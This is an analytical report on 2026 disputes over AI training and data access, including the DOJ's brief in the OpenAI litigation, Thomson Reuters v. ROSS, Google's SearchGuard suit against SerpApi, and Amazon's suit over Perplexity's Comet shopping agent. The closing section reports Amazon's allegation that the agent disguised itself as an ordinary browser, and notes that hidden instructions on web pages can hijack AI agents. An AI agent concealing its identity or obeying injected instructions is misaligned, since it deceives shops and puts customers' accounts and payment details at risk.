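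The theories of dual-role firms predicted that OpenAI would become stricter as its models' answers became more valuable, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's terms already barred customers from using answers to build competing models in early 2023, a few months after it launched ChatGPT and before it began campaigning against distillation. Meta loosened its terms for a time. Its 2023 licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model's answers to improve other companies' language models, but in 2024 it allowed this for Llama 3.1, provided that the new model's name began with "Llama". Meta was giving its models away and wanted other developers to build on them, so it had less to lose from distillation than a company that sold answers.

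### Who gains if training needs a licence?

On 1 September 2026 the American government took the developers' side in the New York litigation. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the Department of Justice told Judge Sidney Stein that the country had a strong interest in a competitive AI industry. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reports that the statement addressed the New York Times's claims but extended its reasoning to those of the book authors and publishers. The filing was apparently the government's first direct intervention in an AI training case, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. Judge Stein doesn't have to follow the statement.

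The department's legal argument resembles Google's. It called training highly transformative and said that judges should assess a model's outputs separately. It also argued against market dilution, a theory the U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed in 2025, saying that copyright doesn't recognise any harm to an old article from a new one that merely competes with it. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, mostly agrees, and points out that Judge Chhabria's remarks on dilution weren't necessary to his decision and that neither side had briefed him on the theory.

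The department also warned that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees. Those companies would then hold an "oligopoly on LLM training due to licensing entry barriers", while the fees would subsidise "old mainstream media companies" (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). It also said that paid licensing would put American companies at a disadvantage internationally (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

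The earlier worked example partly supports the oligopoly argument, since a high price for material drove out the start-up but a moderate one didn't. So the department has a case against expensive licences, but it would need a further argument against cheap ones, such as a royalty that rises with a developer's revenue, and it didn't offer one. Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* notes that the department, in a footnote, takes no position on whether a licensing regime would be feasible.

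If licences would hand the market to the largest companies, Microsoft should welcome them, yet it is arguing against them as a defendant. The most likely explanation is that the lawsuits seek damages for past copying, up to $150,000 for each work if the infringement was wilful. In the example, the platform had copied for free and would never have to pay for it. Any large developer would fight a claim for past copying, so we can infer little from Microsoft's position in court about whether it would oppose a law that charged only for future copying.

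The government doesn't object to every restriction on copying. In April it treated Chinese laboratories' training on American models as a kind of theft, although in September it called it a national interest for American laboratories to train on newspapers. Both positions favour American AI companies, so the September statement shouldn't be read as a general principle about learning from other people's work.

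#### Can licensing cover the whole web?

Sag, a law professor who has defended this kind of fair use for more than a decade, thinks the department missed a better argument, which is that licensing can't work for billions of rights. He says it can work for millions, as when ASCAP collects royalties for songwriters from radio stations and bars that play their music. The widely reported deals cover a tiny fraction of the text that a leading model needs. Sag expects a market for concentrated, valuable sources such as Reddit, but none for the trillions of tokens that developers collect from everywhere else.

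Meta used more than ten trillion tokens of text for Muse Spark, roughly the equivalent of 100 million books if a book runs to 100,000 tokens. Licensing that many books would cost $100 million at a dollar each, which Meta could pay without much trouble, or $300 billion at $3,000 each. Whether licensing would be ruinous therefore depends largely on the price. But someone would still have to find the owner of every forum post and recipe and pay each of them a few cents, and that work could easily cost more than the payments.

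Rights holders answer that copyright doesn't require them to make things convenient for developers. A developer that can't find a work's owner can leave the work out. Digital Content Next, a trade group of online publishers, told Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a huge archive of web pages, that copyright "is not an opt-out regime", according to beSpacific. Rights holders can also point to the deals as evidence that a market exists, which matters under the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original.

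Each side has a point, but about different material. The New York Times has a licensing department and a single set of archives to sell, and Sag doesn't explain why a developer couldn't negotiate with it. His argument is much stronger for people who wrote forum posts years ago and would never answer a licensing request. Some Nordic countries handle a similar problem with extended collective licensing, which lets one organisation license works for owners who never joined it, unless they object. That could cover many of the owners developers can't reach. But it is also an opt-out system, so publishers who object to Google's version on principle would have to explain why they accept this one.

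#### What developers have paid

The known deals don't give a clear price for training. Here are some of the largest.

| Parties | Sum | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and book authors (2025) | $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book | Settling claims over pirated copies |
| OpenAI and News Corp (2024) | Reportedly over $250 million in five years | Use of current and archived articles |
| Google and Reddit (2024) | Reportedly $60 million a year | Access to users' posts |
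| Amazon and the New York Times (2025) | Reportedly $20–25 million a year | Use of articles and recipes, including for training |
| Disney and OpenAI (2025) | $1 billion, from Disney to OpenAI | A stake in OpenAI, alongside a licence for Disney's characters |

The Anthropic settlement is the biggest and the most misleading. According to Contreras, the judge had ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims, so the $3,000 is for having downloaded a book illegally, and a developer that buys and scans a second-hand copy doesn't owe it. Anthropic could afford the $1.5 billion, but most start-ups that had made the same mistake would have closed.

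In Disney's agreement, by contrast, the owner promised money to the developer. LexisNexis reports that the licence let OpenAI use Disney characters in its Sora video generator. An owner that buys a share of a developer gains if the developer does well, so it has a little less reason to want high licence fees across the industry. The deal would have given Disney, which was mainly a content owner, a real interest on the developers' side as well.

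The record companies have used lawsuits to become partners in AI products. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to build a licensed music platform with it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*. Warner Music reached similar settlements with Udio and its competitor Suno. The musicians now suing Google note that it launched Lyria 3 after those settlements. All but one of them had also sued Suno and Udio, but without a record company's bargaining power.

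A general duty to license would probably repeat this pattern. Owners of large, well-organised catalogues would do well, and so would developers that can pay them. Individual creators would get less than they might expect, partly because finding and paying them is costly and partly because many have already signed their rights away to a platform. If Google is right about YouTube's terms, a musician whose songs are there could charge Suno for training but not Google. A licensing law that did not override such terms would make every developer pay except those that own the platforms where people publish.

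## What precedent did Thomson Reuters win as both publisher and AI developer?

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that the start-up ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training on summaries from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS would probably have won under the test Google wants, which judges an AI system by what it produces, because ROSS's search engine for lawyers showed users only passages from public court opinions. Thomson Reuters also sells AI products, so the rule it won as an owner will also apply to it as a developer.

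### How ROSS trained its search engine

Westlaw publishes court opinions, which nobody owns, and adds headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Clicking on a headnote takes the reader to the passage it summarises. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) writes that editors are instructed to keep each headnote under 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, while making sure it makes sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion.

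Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded ROSS after entering an IBM competition. They wanted lawyers to type a plain question and get back the passages that answered it. ROSS had about ten million opinions to search, but its program had to learn which passages answer which questions. ROSS asked Thomson Reuters for a licence, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor, according to the trial court's 2025 opinion (District of Delaware).

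ROSS then hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. So ROSS's program learned from Westlaw's editors how to word a legal question and which passage answered it.

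ROSS hoped to replace Westlaw. It charged similar prices and ran advertisements comparing the two, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed its service the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026).

The ruling covers far fewer headnotes than there were memos. ROSS's own expert found that the memo questions closely resembled 2,830 headnotes while differing significantly from the court opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts and decided that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of those headnotes. In 2023 he had left the main issues to a jury, but in February 2025 he revised that decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters on the 2,243. He then let the parties appeal before trial on whether the headnotes were original and whether ROSS's use of them was fair.

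### Were the headnotes original?

Copyright protects only original expression, but originality requires very little creativity. ROSS argued that an editor who follows a judge's words adds nothing. Law360 reported its objection that a sentence nobody owns in an opinion would become protected as soon as an editor copied it. A group of newer legal research companies, Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025), supported ROSS by citing merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect an expression when there are only a few ways to express the idea.

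Judge Bibas had compared an editor to a sculptor, who makes something new by choosing what to cut away. The appeals judges also found a creative spark in the headnotes, because someone had to decide which points of law mattered and how to phrase them. They left open whether a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly would qualify for copyright, since none of the 2,243 headnotes in the case did that. A competitor that copied only word-for-word headnotes might therefore still win. The 2,243 were among the easiest for Thomson Reuters to defend, because the expert's comparison had selected questions that resembled the headnote and not the opinion.

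Authors Alliance, an authors' group that favours wide access to knowledge, says in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Its objection is strongest for the plainest headnotes. There are few ways to write that a plaintiff has two years to sue, and a publisher that owned one of them could make it harder for others to state the same rule.

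### Why was the training not fair use?

ROSS's best argument was about the first factor, the purpose of the use. Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers, whereas ROSS used them in training and never showed them to anyone. Brinsa reports that the court accepted this was "arguably" a slight difference but looked at the purpose of the training. Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a product that did the same. The judges called the use "minimally transformative, at best."

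They also explained why two lines of earlier cases didn't help ROSS. Google scanned whole libraries to build a search tool that could lead readers to buy the books, while ROSS wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw. In the software cases, companies had to copy code to reach parts of a program that copyright doesn't protect, or to make programs work together. ROSS didn't need to copy the headnotes, because it had ten million free opinions from which its contractors could have written questions. They used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying."

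ROSS had also tried to log in to Westlaw with an investor's account after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and one of its employees had posed as a lawyer practising alone. The judges said that if good faith matters to fair use at all, this conduct counted against ROSS.

The second factor, the nature of the work, slightly favoured ROSS because the headnotes were published and mostly factual. On the third, the amount copied, ROSS said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, though the 2,243 in dispute are about 0.008%. The court instead considered whether ROSS took more than it needed, and treated each headnote as a complete work.

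Brinsa reports that the court sided with Thomson Reuters on market harm, the fourth fair use factor, because ROSS meant its product to replace Westlaw. ROSS's product contained no headnotes, so the harm came from competition, not from circulating copies. That puts the ruling fairly close to the market dilution theory, which Judge Chhabria raised in Meta's case and the Justice Department rejects. But ROSS's product competed with one particular service, so a judge could accept this kind of harm and still reject dilution.

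Competition decided the two most important fair use factors, purpose and market effect. At the oral argument in June, ROSS conceded that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user, according to *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a note by the law firm Sterne Kessler. If ROSS had instead trained a program on the same 2,243 headnotes to spot misprints in court filings, it would have copied just as much, but for a different purpose and without costing Westlaw any subscribers.

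An earlier case shows that the Third Circuit doesn't always favour publishers over start-ups. In April 2026 it held that UpCodes, a for-profit company, would probably succeed with a fair use defence for republishing in full the technical standards that governments had written into building codes. UpCodes was giving people access to the law, and the trial judge had found the evidence of market harm "at best equivocal," according to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*. Although UpCodes showed whole documents to the public and ROSS showed the summaries it copied to nobody, UpCodes had the better case because the text it copied had become law and the publisher couldn't prove that it had lost business.

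### Does the ruling apply to generative AI?

The court said that ROSS's program did not write anything and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges took care to separate the case from generative AI, but that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately. ROSS had pointed the court to the Justice Department's statement in the OpenAI litigation, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement didn't support ROSS.

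The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks developers should worry about the case (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Brinsa had already argued that the case is not a ruling on ChatGPT, though he thinks its method could spread. The two views are compatible, because a judge in New York could agree that ROSS's product was nothing like ChatGPT and still ask, as the Third Circuit did, what the finished product is for.

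Developers of general models would have better arguments than ROSS had. A chatbot that helps with homework, code and travel plans has no single purpose to compare with a newspaper's. ROSS could have used ten million free judicial opinions, but there is no comparable free stock of modern novels and journalism, so developers can argue that they had to copy. Publishers would reply that developers can buy licences, and that the software cases excused copying only to reach material nobody owned. Developers would answer that nobody owns the patterns of language either. The ROSS ruling helps neither side much on that point, because ROSS's contractors copied headnotes for their wording and their links to passages when they could have done the work themselves.

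### Can an owner use the ruling to shut out entrants?

Thomson Reuters had trained its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus, on its headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves mentions this in one sentence among the facts, which a critic could call the most important sentence in the opinion. A company that owned the material and also developed AI refused to license it to a competitor, the competitor used it anyway, and the courts ruled for the owner. This is the input foreclosure that economists such as Rey and Tirole describe.

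Hart and Tirole argued that an archive owner who merges with a developer gains a motive to withhold the archive. After this ruling, the merged company also has a better legal argument for withholding it, since judges will ask whether the copier's product serves the same purpose and takes the same customers. A newspaper that sells only articles has to show that people ask ChatGPT questions instead of subscribing. If the newspaper also sells a chatbot trained on its archive, it can point to customers who chose ChatGPT over that chatbot. An owner can therefore strengthen a copyright claim by launching an AI product, and with each new market it enters, more kinds of copying count as competition.

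The precedent's reach depends on how broadly judges describe a use's purpose. Authors Alliance (2025), in its amicus brief for ROSS, argued that a distinct use should count in the copier's favour even if the two companies are in the same business. Teaching a program to rank passages would then have a different purpose from summarising opinions for lawyers. Training almost always has a new purpose when described that narrowly, but under a description as broad as "informing people", a chatbot shares its purpose with every newspaper and encyclopedia. "Finding relevant law" falls in between. A broader description makes the ruling more useful to a large copyright owner with many products.

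The critic's account is weakened by the fact that Thomson Reuters would probably have won without WestSearch Plus, because the judges compared ROSS with Westlaw as a whole, and Westlaw was a search service long before it used AI. Judge Bibas had also said that it didn't matter whether Thomson Reuters had trained its own tools, since harm to a potential market for training data was enough. His reasoning makes the owner's AI product less important but helps owners more, because an owner that has never sold an AI product or a training licence can still claim a loss.

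Claiming harm to a licensing market is somewhat circular when the owner has refused to license. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* describes how Thomson Reuters turned down ROSS's request for a licence and also claimed harm to an emerging market for AI training licences. ROSS argued that no market for headnotes existed. Copyright owners are entitled to refuse, and if they later changed their minds, a licence would be worth less if everyone had already copied the material. Still, a court that relied only on lost licence fees would reward owners for fees they never intended to collect, at least from competitors.

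Headnotes also weren't essential in the economists' sense, since ROSS could have replaced them. Suppose that writing a question from scratch took an extra half hour at $60 an hour. For 25,000 memos, that would have cost $750,000, which is a lot for a start-up but perhaps less than defending a copyright suit for years. The lawsuit drove ROSS out of business four years before a judge decided that it had infringed. In the example of the platform and the start-up, the cost of defending the copying had the same effect. A clear precedent may even help the next legal start-up, which now knows to pay people to write questions from scratch.

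### Does the same rule bind Thomson Reuters?

The rule is balanced, because a rival such as LexisNexis could sue Thomson Reuters on the same grounds if it trained Westlaw's search on the rival's summaries. Fifteen law professors, among them Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues (2025), told the court in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* that training an AI system to perform the same function as the original weighs against fair use. This is an ordinary principle that would also count against a publisher who copied Westlaw's headnotes into a printed guide for lawyers. Without some protection of this kind, Thomson Reuters would have less reason to pay editors to write headnotes.

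But the equal terms put little burden on Thomson Reuters, which has 28 million headnotes and no great need for anyone else's. It does need generative models from outside developers, who trained them on other people's writing. A broad ruling against AI training could make those models more expensive.

This may explain why Thomson Reuters asked for something narrower. It told the court that other AI companies might be able to argue that their systems benefit the public with new creations, but that ROSS, as a Westlaw competitor, could not. According to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, it also wrote in its brief that ROSS's copying "was theft." If mixed interests lead to balance, one would expect this moderation, since the company left room for the kind of training it relies on. But a careful lawyer would do the same for any client, because a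 narrow argument is easier to win. Either way, the outcome suits Thomson Reuters in both roles, since it stops the copying that hurts Westlaw and leaves the developers who supply the company to defend their own cases.

### Who supported each side?

The briefs listed in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World) suggest that companies chose sides according to what they owned. RELX, which owns LexisNexis, supported Thomson Reuters, its main competitor. RELX has summaries and AI products of its own, so both companies gain when newcomers can't copy their work. If the ruling mainly strengthened Thomson Reuters against other legal publishers, we would expect RELX to have opposed it. RELX's support therefore fits the reciprocity theory.

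Disney, other film studios and the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, also supported Thomson Reuters, although none of them sells legal research. They presumably cared about the generative AI cases to come. Disney agreed to license its characters to OpenAI in the same year, so it objected to developers using its work without permission rather than to AI itself.

Among ROSS's supporters, the newer legal research companies and the non-profit Free Law Project had an obvious interest in cheaper material. Free Law Project (2025) argued in a joint brief that headnotes are short factual summaries without enough creativity for copyright. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association have no legal database to sell, so self-interest doesn't explain every brief. Authors Alliance warned that the trial court's reasoning could inhibit people with no connection to AI, such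 as researchers who copy material to extract facts and artists who learn by sketching famous paintings, according to IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company's Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025). The artists are probably safe, since their sketches rarely compete with the paintings. Researchers have more reason to worry if they sell a database that competes with the one they copied from.

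The ruling is much less useful to dual-role firms that control material without owning the copyright. Google can't use it to protect most YouTube videos, and OpenAI may be unable to use it to protect ChatGPT's answers. For both firms, the precedent is mostly a threat to their own AI training. It is most useful to companies such as Thomson Reuters or Disney, whose own employees or contractors made the material.

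### Has the ruling survived, and have other courts followed it?

ROSS wants the full Third Circuit to rehear the case en banc. In October it asked for an extension until 3 November to file its petition, and Thomson Reuters didn't object, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). ROSS has since filed, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question," according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Judge Bibas normally sits on the Third Circuit but was filling in as a trial judge in this case, and federal law bars judges from hearing appeals against their own decisions. There was no reported decision on the petition by early December 2026. ROSS also reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

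Unless one of those requests succeeds, the ruling binds every federal trial court in the Third Circuit, including Delaware's. Copyright owners can often sue American AI companies there because many are incorporated in the state. The New York judge in the OpenAI litigation doesn't have to follow the ruling.

Other courts don't yet appear to have relied on the decision, but the parties' supporters have begun to cite it. In a brief of 29 October backing the newspapers and authors against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) cites it while arguing that AI training isn't transformative. The Alliance also objects that the defendants treat earlier fair use cases as if they settled new ones, when the Supreme Court wants each case judged on its own facts. OpenAI could raise the same objection to the Alliance's use of ROSS.

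## What happens when these firms sue to keep others out of their own services?

The ROSS ruling does little to protect Google's search results, which are mostly links to and extracts from other people's pages, or Amazon's shop, where outside sellers supply many of the goods. Both companies have therefore sued under laws against unauthorized access, Google under anti-circumvention law and Amazon under computer-access law. Google has lost twice. Amazon won an injunction in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted it in August.

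Site owners had first tried computer-access and contract law. In 2017 LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, told the data company hiQ Labs to stop scraping its members' public profiles. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in 2019 and again in 2022 that computer-access law probably doesn't cover pages that anyone can open without a password. hiQ still lost, because a trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and it accepted a $500,000 judgment. Meta's contract claim against the scraping company Bright Data failed in January 2024, when a judge held that Facebook's and Instagram's terms did not stop Bright Data from collecting public posts while logged out. (Meta had paid Bright Data to scrape other companies' shopping sites.) X lost to Bright Data a few months later, in a ruling that Google has since cited against the Lyria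 musicians.

After these rulings, a platform could not rely on contract or computer-access law to protect public pages. Google instead tried section 1201, which bans breaking technical locks.

### Google's lock on its search results

SerpApi, a company of about 42 people in Austin, Texas, runs customers' queries on Google and returns the results as data that a program can use. Marketing firms buy this service to see where their clients rank, and an AI company could use it to give a chatbot current information. SerpApi's customers include Nvidia, Uber, Adobe and the AI search company Perplexity, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

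Google (2025) explains in its complaint how it tries to keep such companies out. When a search arrives from a source Google doesn't recognise, an anti-bot system called SearchGuard sends back JavaScript code, which the visitor's browser runs to return details about itself and the visitor. An ordinary person never notices this. Software that sends searches in bulk usually can't give the right answer, and SearchGuard then withholds the results. Some visitors also have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines.

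Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 and it blocked SerpApi, but SerpApi had workarounds within weeks. Google alleges that SerpApi misrepresents the device, software or location behind a search, and that it solves SearchGuard's challenge once and shares the resulting pass with machines around the world. SerpApi's founder has spoken of "creating fake browsers" that look to Google like normal users. Google estimates that SerpApi sends it hundreds of millions of automated searches a day, which Novaknown calculates would be roughly 1.5% to 6.5% of all Google searches.

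Google sued SerpApi on 19 December 2025, making two claims under section 1201: that SerpApi bypassed a lock and that it offered others a service for doing so. Google did not allege copyright infringement, since other people own the works in its results. It did not claim breach of contract either, although its terms forbid automated access that ignores robots.txt.

Damages under Section 1201 range from $200 to $2,500 per violation. SerpApi calculated that the minimum, applied to Google's estimate of its searches, comes to $7.06 trillion, which implies about 35 billion violations. SerpApi reportedly earns a few million dollars a year. Google argued that, because of this gap, damages could never make up for the harm and it needed an injunction.

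In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), presented the suit as a defence of other people's rights. She wrote that the scraping overrode the choices of websites and rights holders about who may have their content. But much of the harm alleged in the complaint has little to do with copyright. Google says automated searches use its computing power and earn it no revenue, which would be equally true if its pages contained no copyrighted material. Google has a stronger argument when it says that it pays for photographs and posts that SerpApi then passes on to companies that paid nothing.

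### Why the judge dismissed the case twice

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed both claims on 20 July 2026. Section 1201 protects a lock only if it controls access to a copyrighted work. Google had told her that a Knowledge Panel, the information box beside the links, often accompanies its results and "may contain some copyrighted content." She concluded that only some results pages contain copyrighted work. She permanently dismissed the claims over the rest because no redrafting could save them, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026).

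Google had a different problem with pages that show a licensed picture in the Knowledge Panel. The lock must operate "with the authority of the copyright owner", a phrase that Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismisses Google's DMCA anti-circumvention claim v. SerpApi* treats as central to this part of the order. Google's licences let it display the pictures, but Google hadn't described any terms from which the judge could infer that the photographers or other owners had also authorised SearchGuard. She gave Google 21 days to try again.

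On 10 August, the last day, Google filed an amended complaint that named four sources of permission. The table compares Google's allegations, as reported in PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms* (2026), with SerpApi's replies in its motion to dismiss (SerpApi, 2026).

| Claimed source of permission | What Google alleged | What SerpApi replied |
|---|---|---|
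| An unnamed partner with copyrights in millions of works | Since 2017 its contracts have obliged Google to make reasonable efforts against "unauthorized third-party access" | The phrase could mean hacking into Google's servers; nobody needs authorisation to open a public page |
| An unnamed content provider | Google must ensure that outsiders can't download the material | Taken literally, Google would break the contract whenever a user saved a picture; downloading is copying, not access |
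| Reddit | The licence tells Google not to enable others to extract and sell the content, and Reddit asked Google to block scrapers | Users own their posts, and Google cites no permission from them |
| Google's own Privacy Policy | It promises to protect uploaded photos and reviews from unauthorised access | It is a notice about personal data that never mentions copyright |

SerpApi's reply about downloads is clever but a little too literal, since a picture library that asks for protection against downloading is presumably worried about bulk copying, not about one fan saving a photo of a baseball player. Reddit's request to Google also looks like real permission, at least for anything Reddit owns. But SerpApi also answered that Google hadn't quoted the terms it relied on from any of the three contracts, and that is hard to rebut. Google had the contracts and could have quoted them, but it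 may have preferred not to show its competitors or its other licensors what it had agreed to.

SerpApi also challenged the examples Google showed the judge, which were Knowledge Panels with photographs of Willie Mays and Babe Ruth. It pointed out that the Ruth photograph dates from 1921 and is in the public domain, and that Google hadn't alleged that the 1951 Mays photograph was still in copyright.

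On 9 November Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four sources, calling the allegations about the unnamed partner "bare and conclusory." She gave Google until 30 November to amend once more, or she would dismiss the case with prejudice, meaning that Google could not bring it again (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*). No third complaint had been reported by early December. Even if Google missed the deadline, it may not have given up, because a final dismissal would let it appeal.

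Schwartz stresses that the judge did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful. Google also won several points of law across the two orders:

- A company can sue under section 1201 if a violation has injured it, even if it owns no copyright.
- Disguising software as a person's browser and sharing one solved challenge among many machines count as circumvention, if Google can prove that SerpApi did this.
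- A company can be liable for providing a circumvention service without selling it.
- Copyright owners can authorise a lock without a written contract.

These rulings may help a newspaper more than they help Google. A publisher owns the articles its staff write, so it doesn't have to show that anyone else authorized the lock on them. If a scraper disguised itself to get past the publisher's anti-bot system, the publisher could cite what Judge Gonzalez Rogers said about circumvention and ask for at least $200 each time. Her approach is balanced, since the same rule would apply to Google if it ever circumvented the protections on a newspaper's site, but as a trial judge she doesn't bind other courts. It also favors owners over platforms that host other people's work. YouTube might struggle to bring such a claim unless its terms gave it the uploaders' authority.

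### The trouble with describing a results page

Google has to be careful about how it describes its search results. If few of them contain copyrighted work, SearchGuard mostly protects links and facts, which copyright doesn't cover. But if Google says that a great many do, it is telling a federal judge that it builds its pages from other people's work. Publishers are suing it for doing that, including for using their articles in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the links. Google's first complaint leaned towards saying that a great many do, referring to "countless copyrighted works" that rights holders had licensed to it.

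Meredith Rose, a DMCA specialist at the non-profit Public Knowledge, told Ars Technica that Google's lawyers had "talked themselves into a little bit of a corner." After the July ruling, Stan (2026) suggested in *Court tosses Google's DMCA suit against scraper SerpApi* that refiling might force Google to admit how much unlicensed content its results contain.

Google can avoid an awkward admission by limiting its claim to works it has licensed, since there is nothing embarrassing about paying for a photograph. It seems to have done this. SerpApi noted that the amended complaint did not try to revive claims over Google's AI-generated answers or over copyrighted material that Google itself scrapes from other sites. The narrower claim leaves most of the page unprotected, including the parts that an AI company competing with Google would probably care about more than a portrait of Babe Ruth.

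Google's complaints about SerpApi also give publishers arguments they can use against Google. PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open* (2026) compares those complaints with what publishers allege about Google. Google and the publishers each accuse a company of taking content without paying, making money from it and undermining the investment of whoever produced it.

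Google can answer that its crawler identifies itself and obeys robots.txt, while SerpApi's software pretends to be a person. That difference would probably defeat a section 1201 claim by a publisher against Google, because Google hasn't bypassed anything. It is a weaker answer to the publishers' main complaint, which is about market power rather than bypassing access controls. They say they can't keep their articles out of Google's AI features without also losing visitors from its search engine.

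A third complaint would also have a drawback for Google even if it succeeded. Judge Gonzalez Rogers has paused discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents. If the claims survive, SerpApi's lawyers can ask for the licences, the identities of the two unnamed partners and records of the negotiations behind the clauses. A court can keep such papers from the public, but SerpApi's lawyers would still see them.

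### How Reddit got further with the same lock

In October 2025 Reddit (2025) sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other data companies, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, in New York. It alleged that the scrapers got past both Reddit's protections and Google's, because they also collected Reddit posts from Google's results pages. Figures that Google provided in response to a subpoena indicate that SerpApi opened about 1.8 billion results pages containing Reddit material between 1 and 13 July 2025.

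In late July 2026, shortly after Google's first defeat, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed some of Reddit's claims but let it pursue the central one, that the defendants had bypassed SearchGuard to get Reddit users' posts. Reddit has therefore had more success in court over SearchGuard than Google, which built it.

The two judges were ruling on different complaints. Reddit identified particular posts and explained how it had permission to protect them. Its users grant it a broad licence, and it publishes a Public Content Policy on what others may do with users' posts. Judge Engelmayer found this enough for the case to continue. He didn't accept Reddit's privacy promises as a source of permission, and SerpApi then quoted that part of his ruling against Google's Privacy Policy.

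Reddit could still lose. Google's results show only snippets of Reddit posts, usually no more than a few sentences, and Judge Engelmayer put off deciding whether these are original enough for copyright. Copyright may well protect a post that explains how to fix a boiler but might not protect the one line of it that Google shows. If most snippets aren't original enough, Reddit faces the same problem as Google.

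Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, opposes both suits as attempts to charge for access to the open web. In *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (Masnick, 2026), he objects that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, that SerpApi was scraping Google, not Reddit, and that none of the defendants had signed the licence between Reddit and Google. The last objection is the strongest. Reddit tells its users that anyone can read their posts, with or without an account. If Reddit wins, it will be able to sell those posts to one search engine and sue a company that collects them from that engine's public pages.

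Google would benefit if Reddit won its case, even if Google didn't win its own. Its licence for Reddit's posts is worth more if AI rivals can't get them from Google's results by paying for a SerpApi subscription. Unlike the platform in the worked example, Google licenses this material from another company, Reddit, which is suing those who get it through Google's results.

Video creators are relying on YouTube's technical protections in similar suits against AI developers such as ByteDance. Because they own their videos, they can supply the permission that Google couldn't show for its search results. They still have to prove that the protections control access and that the developer bypassed them.

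### Amazon and the shopping agent

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an AI agent. A customer can ask the agent to find a product and order it through the customer's own Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, then sued the company in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The hiQ ruling doesn't settle this dispute, because an Amazon account is behind a password. The customer has the password and wants to let the agent in, but Amazon wants to keep it out, so the question is whose permission counts. An older Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to favor Amazon. The court held that a company broke the law by continuing to use Facebook members' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the members had consented. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order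 that applies while the case continues.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August and refused in September to reconsider. An appeal of this kind doesn't normally end a lawsuit, so Amazon could continue with its case. But Amazon lost the order that kept Perplexity out in the meantime, which may matter more than who wins at trial because this market changes so fast.

Amazon's main public argument is about security and honesty. Amazon says that Perplexity's agent passed itself off as an ordinary browser, and that agents that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. This is a strong argument. A customer's account contains addresses, saved cards and years of orders, and a malicious web page can sometimes trick an AI agent into following hidden instructions. Fraud is also harder to spot when a shop can't tell an agent from a person.

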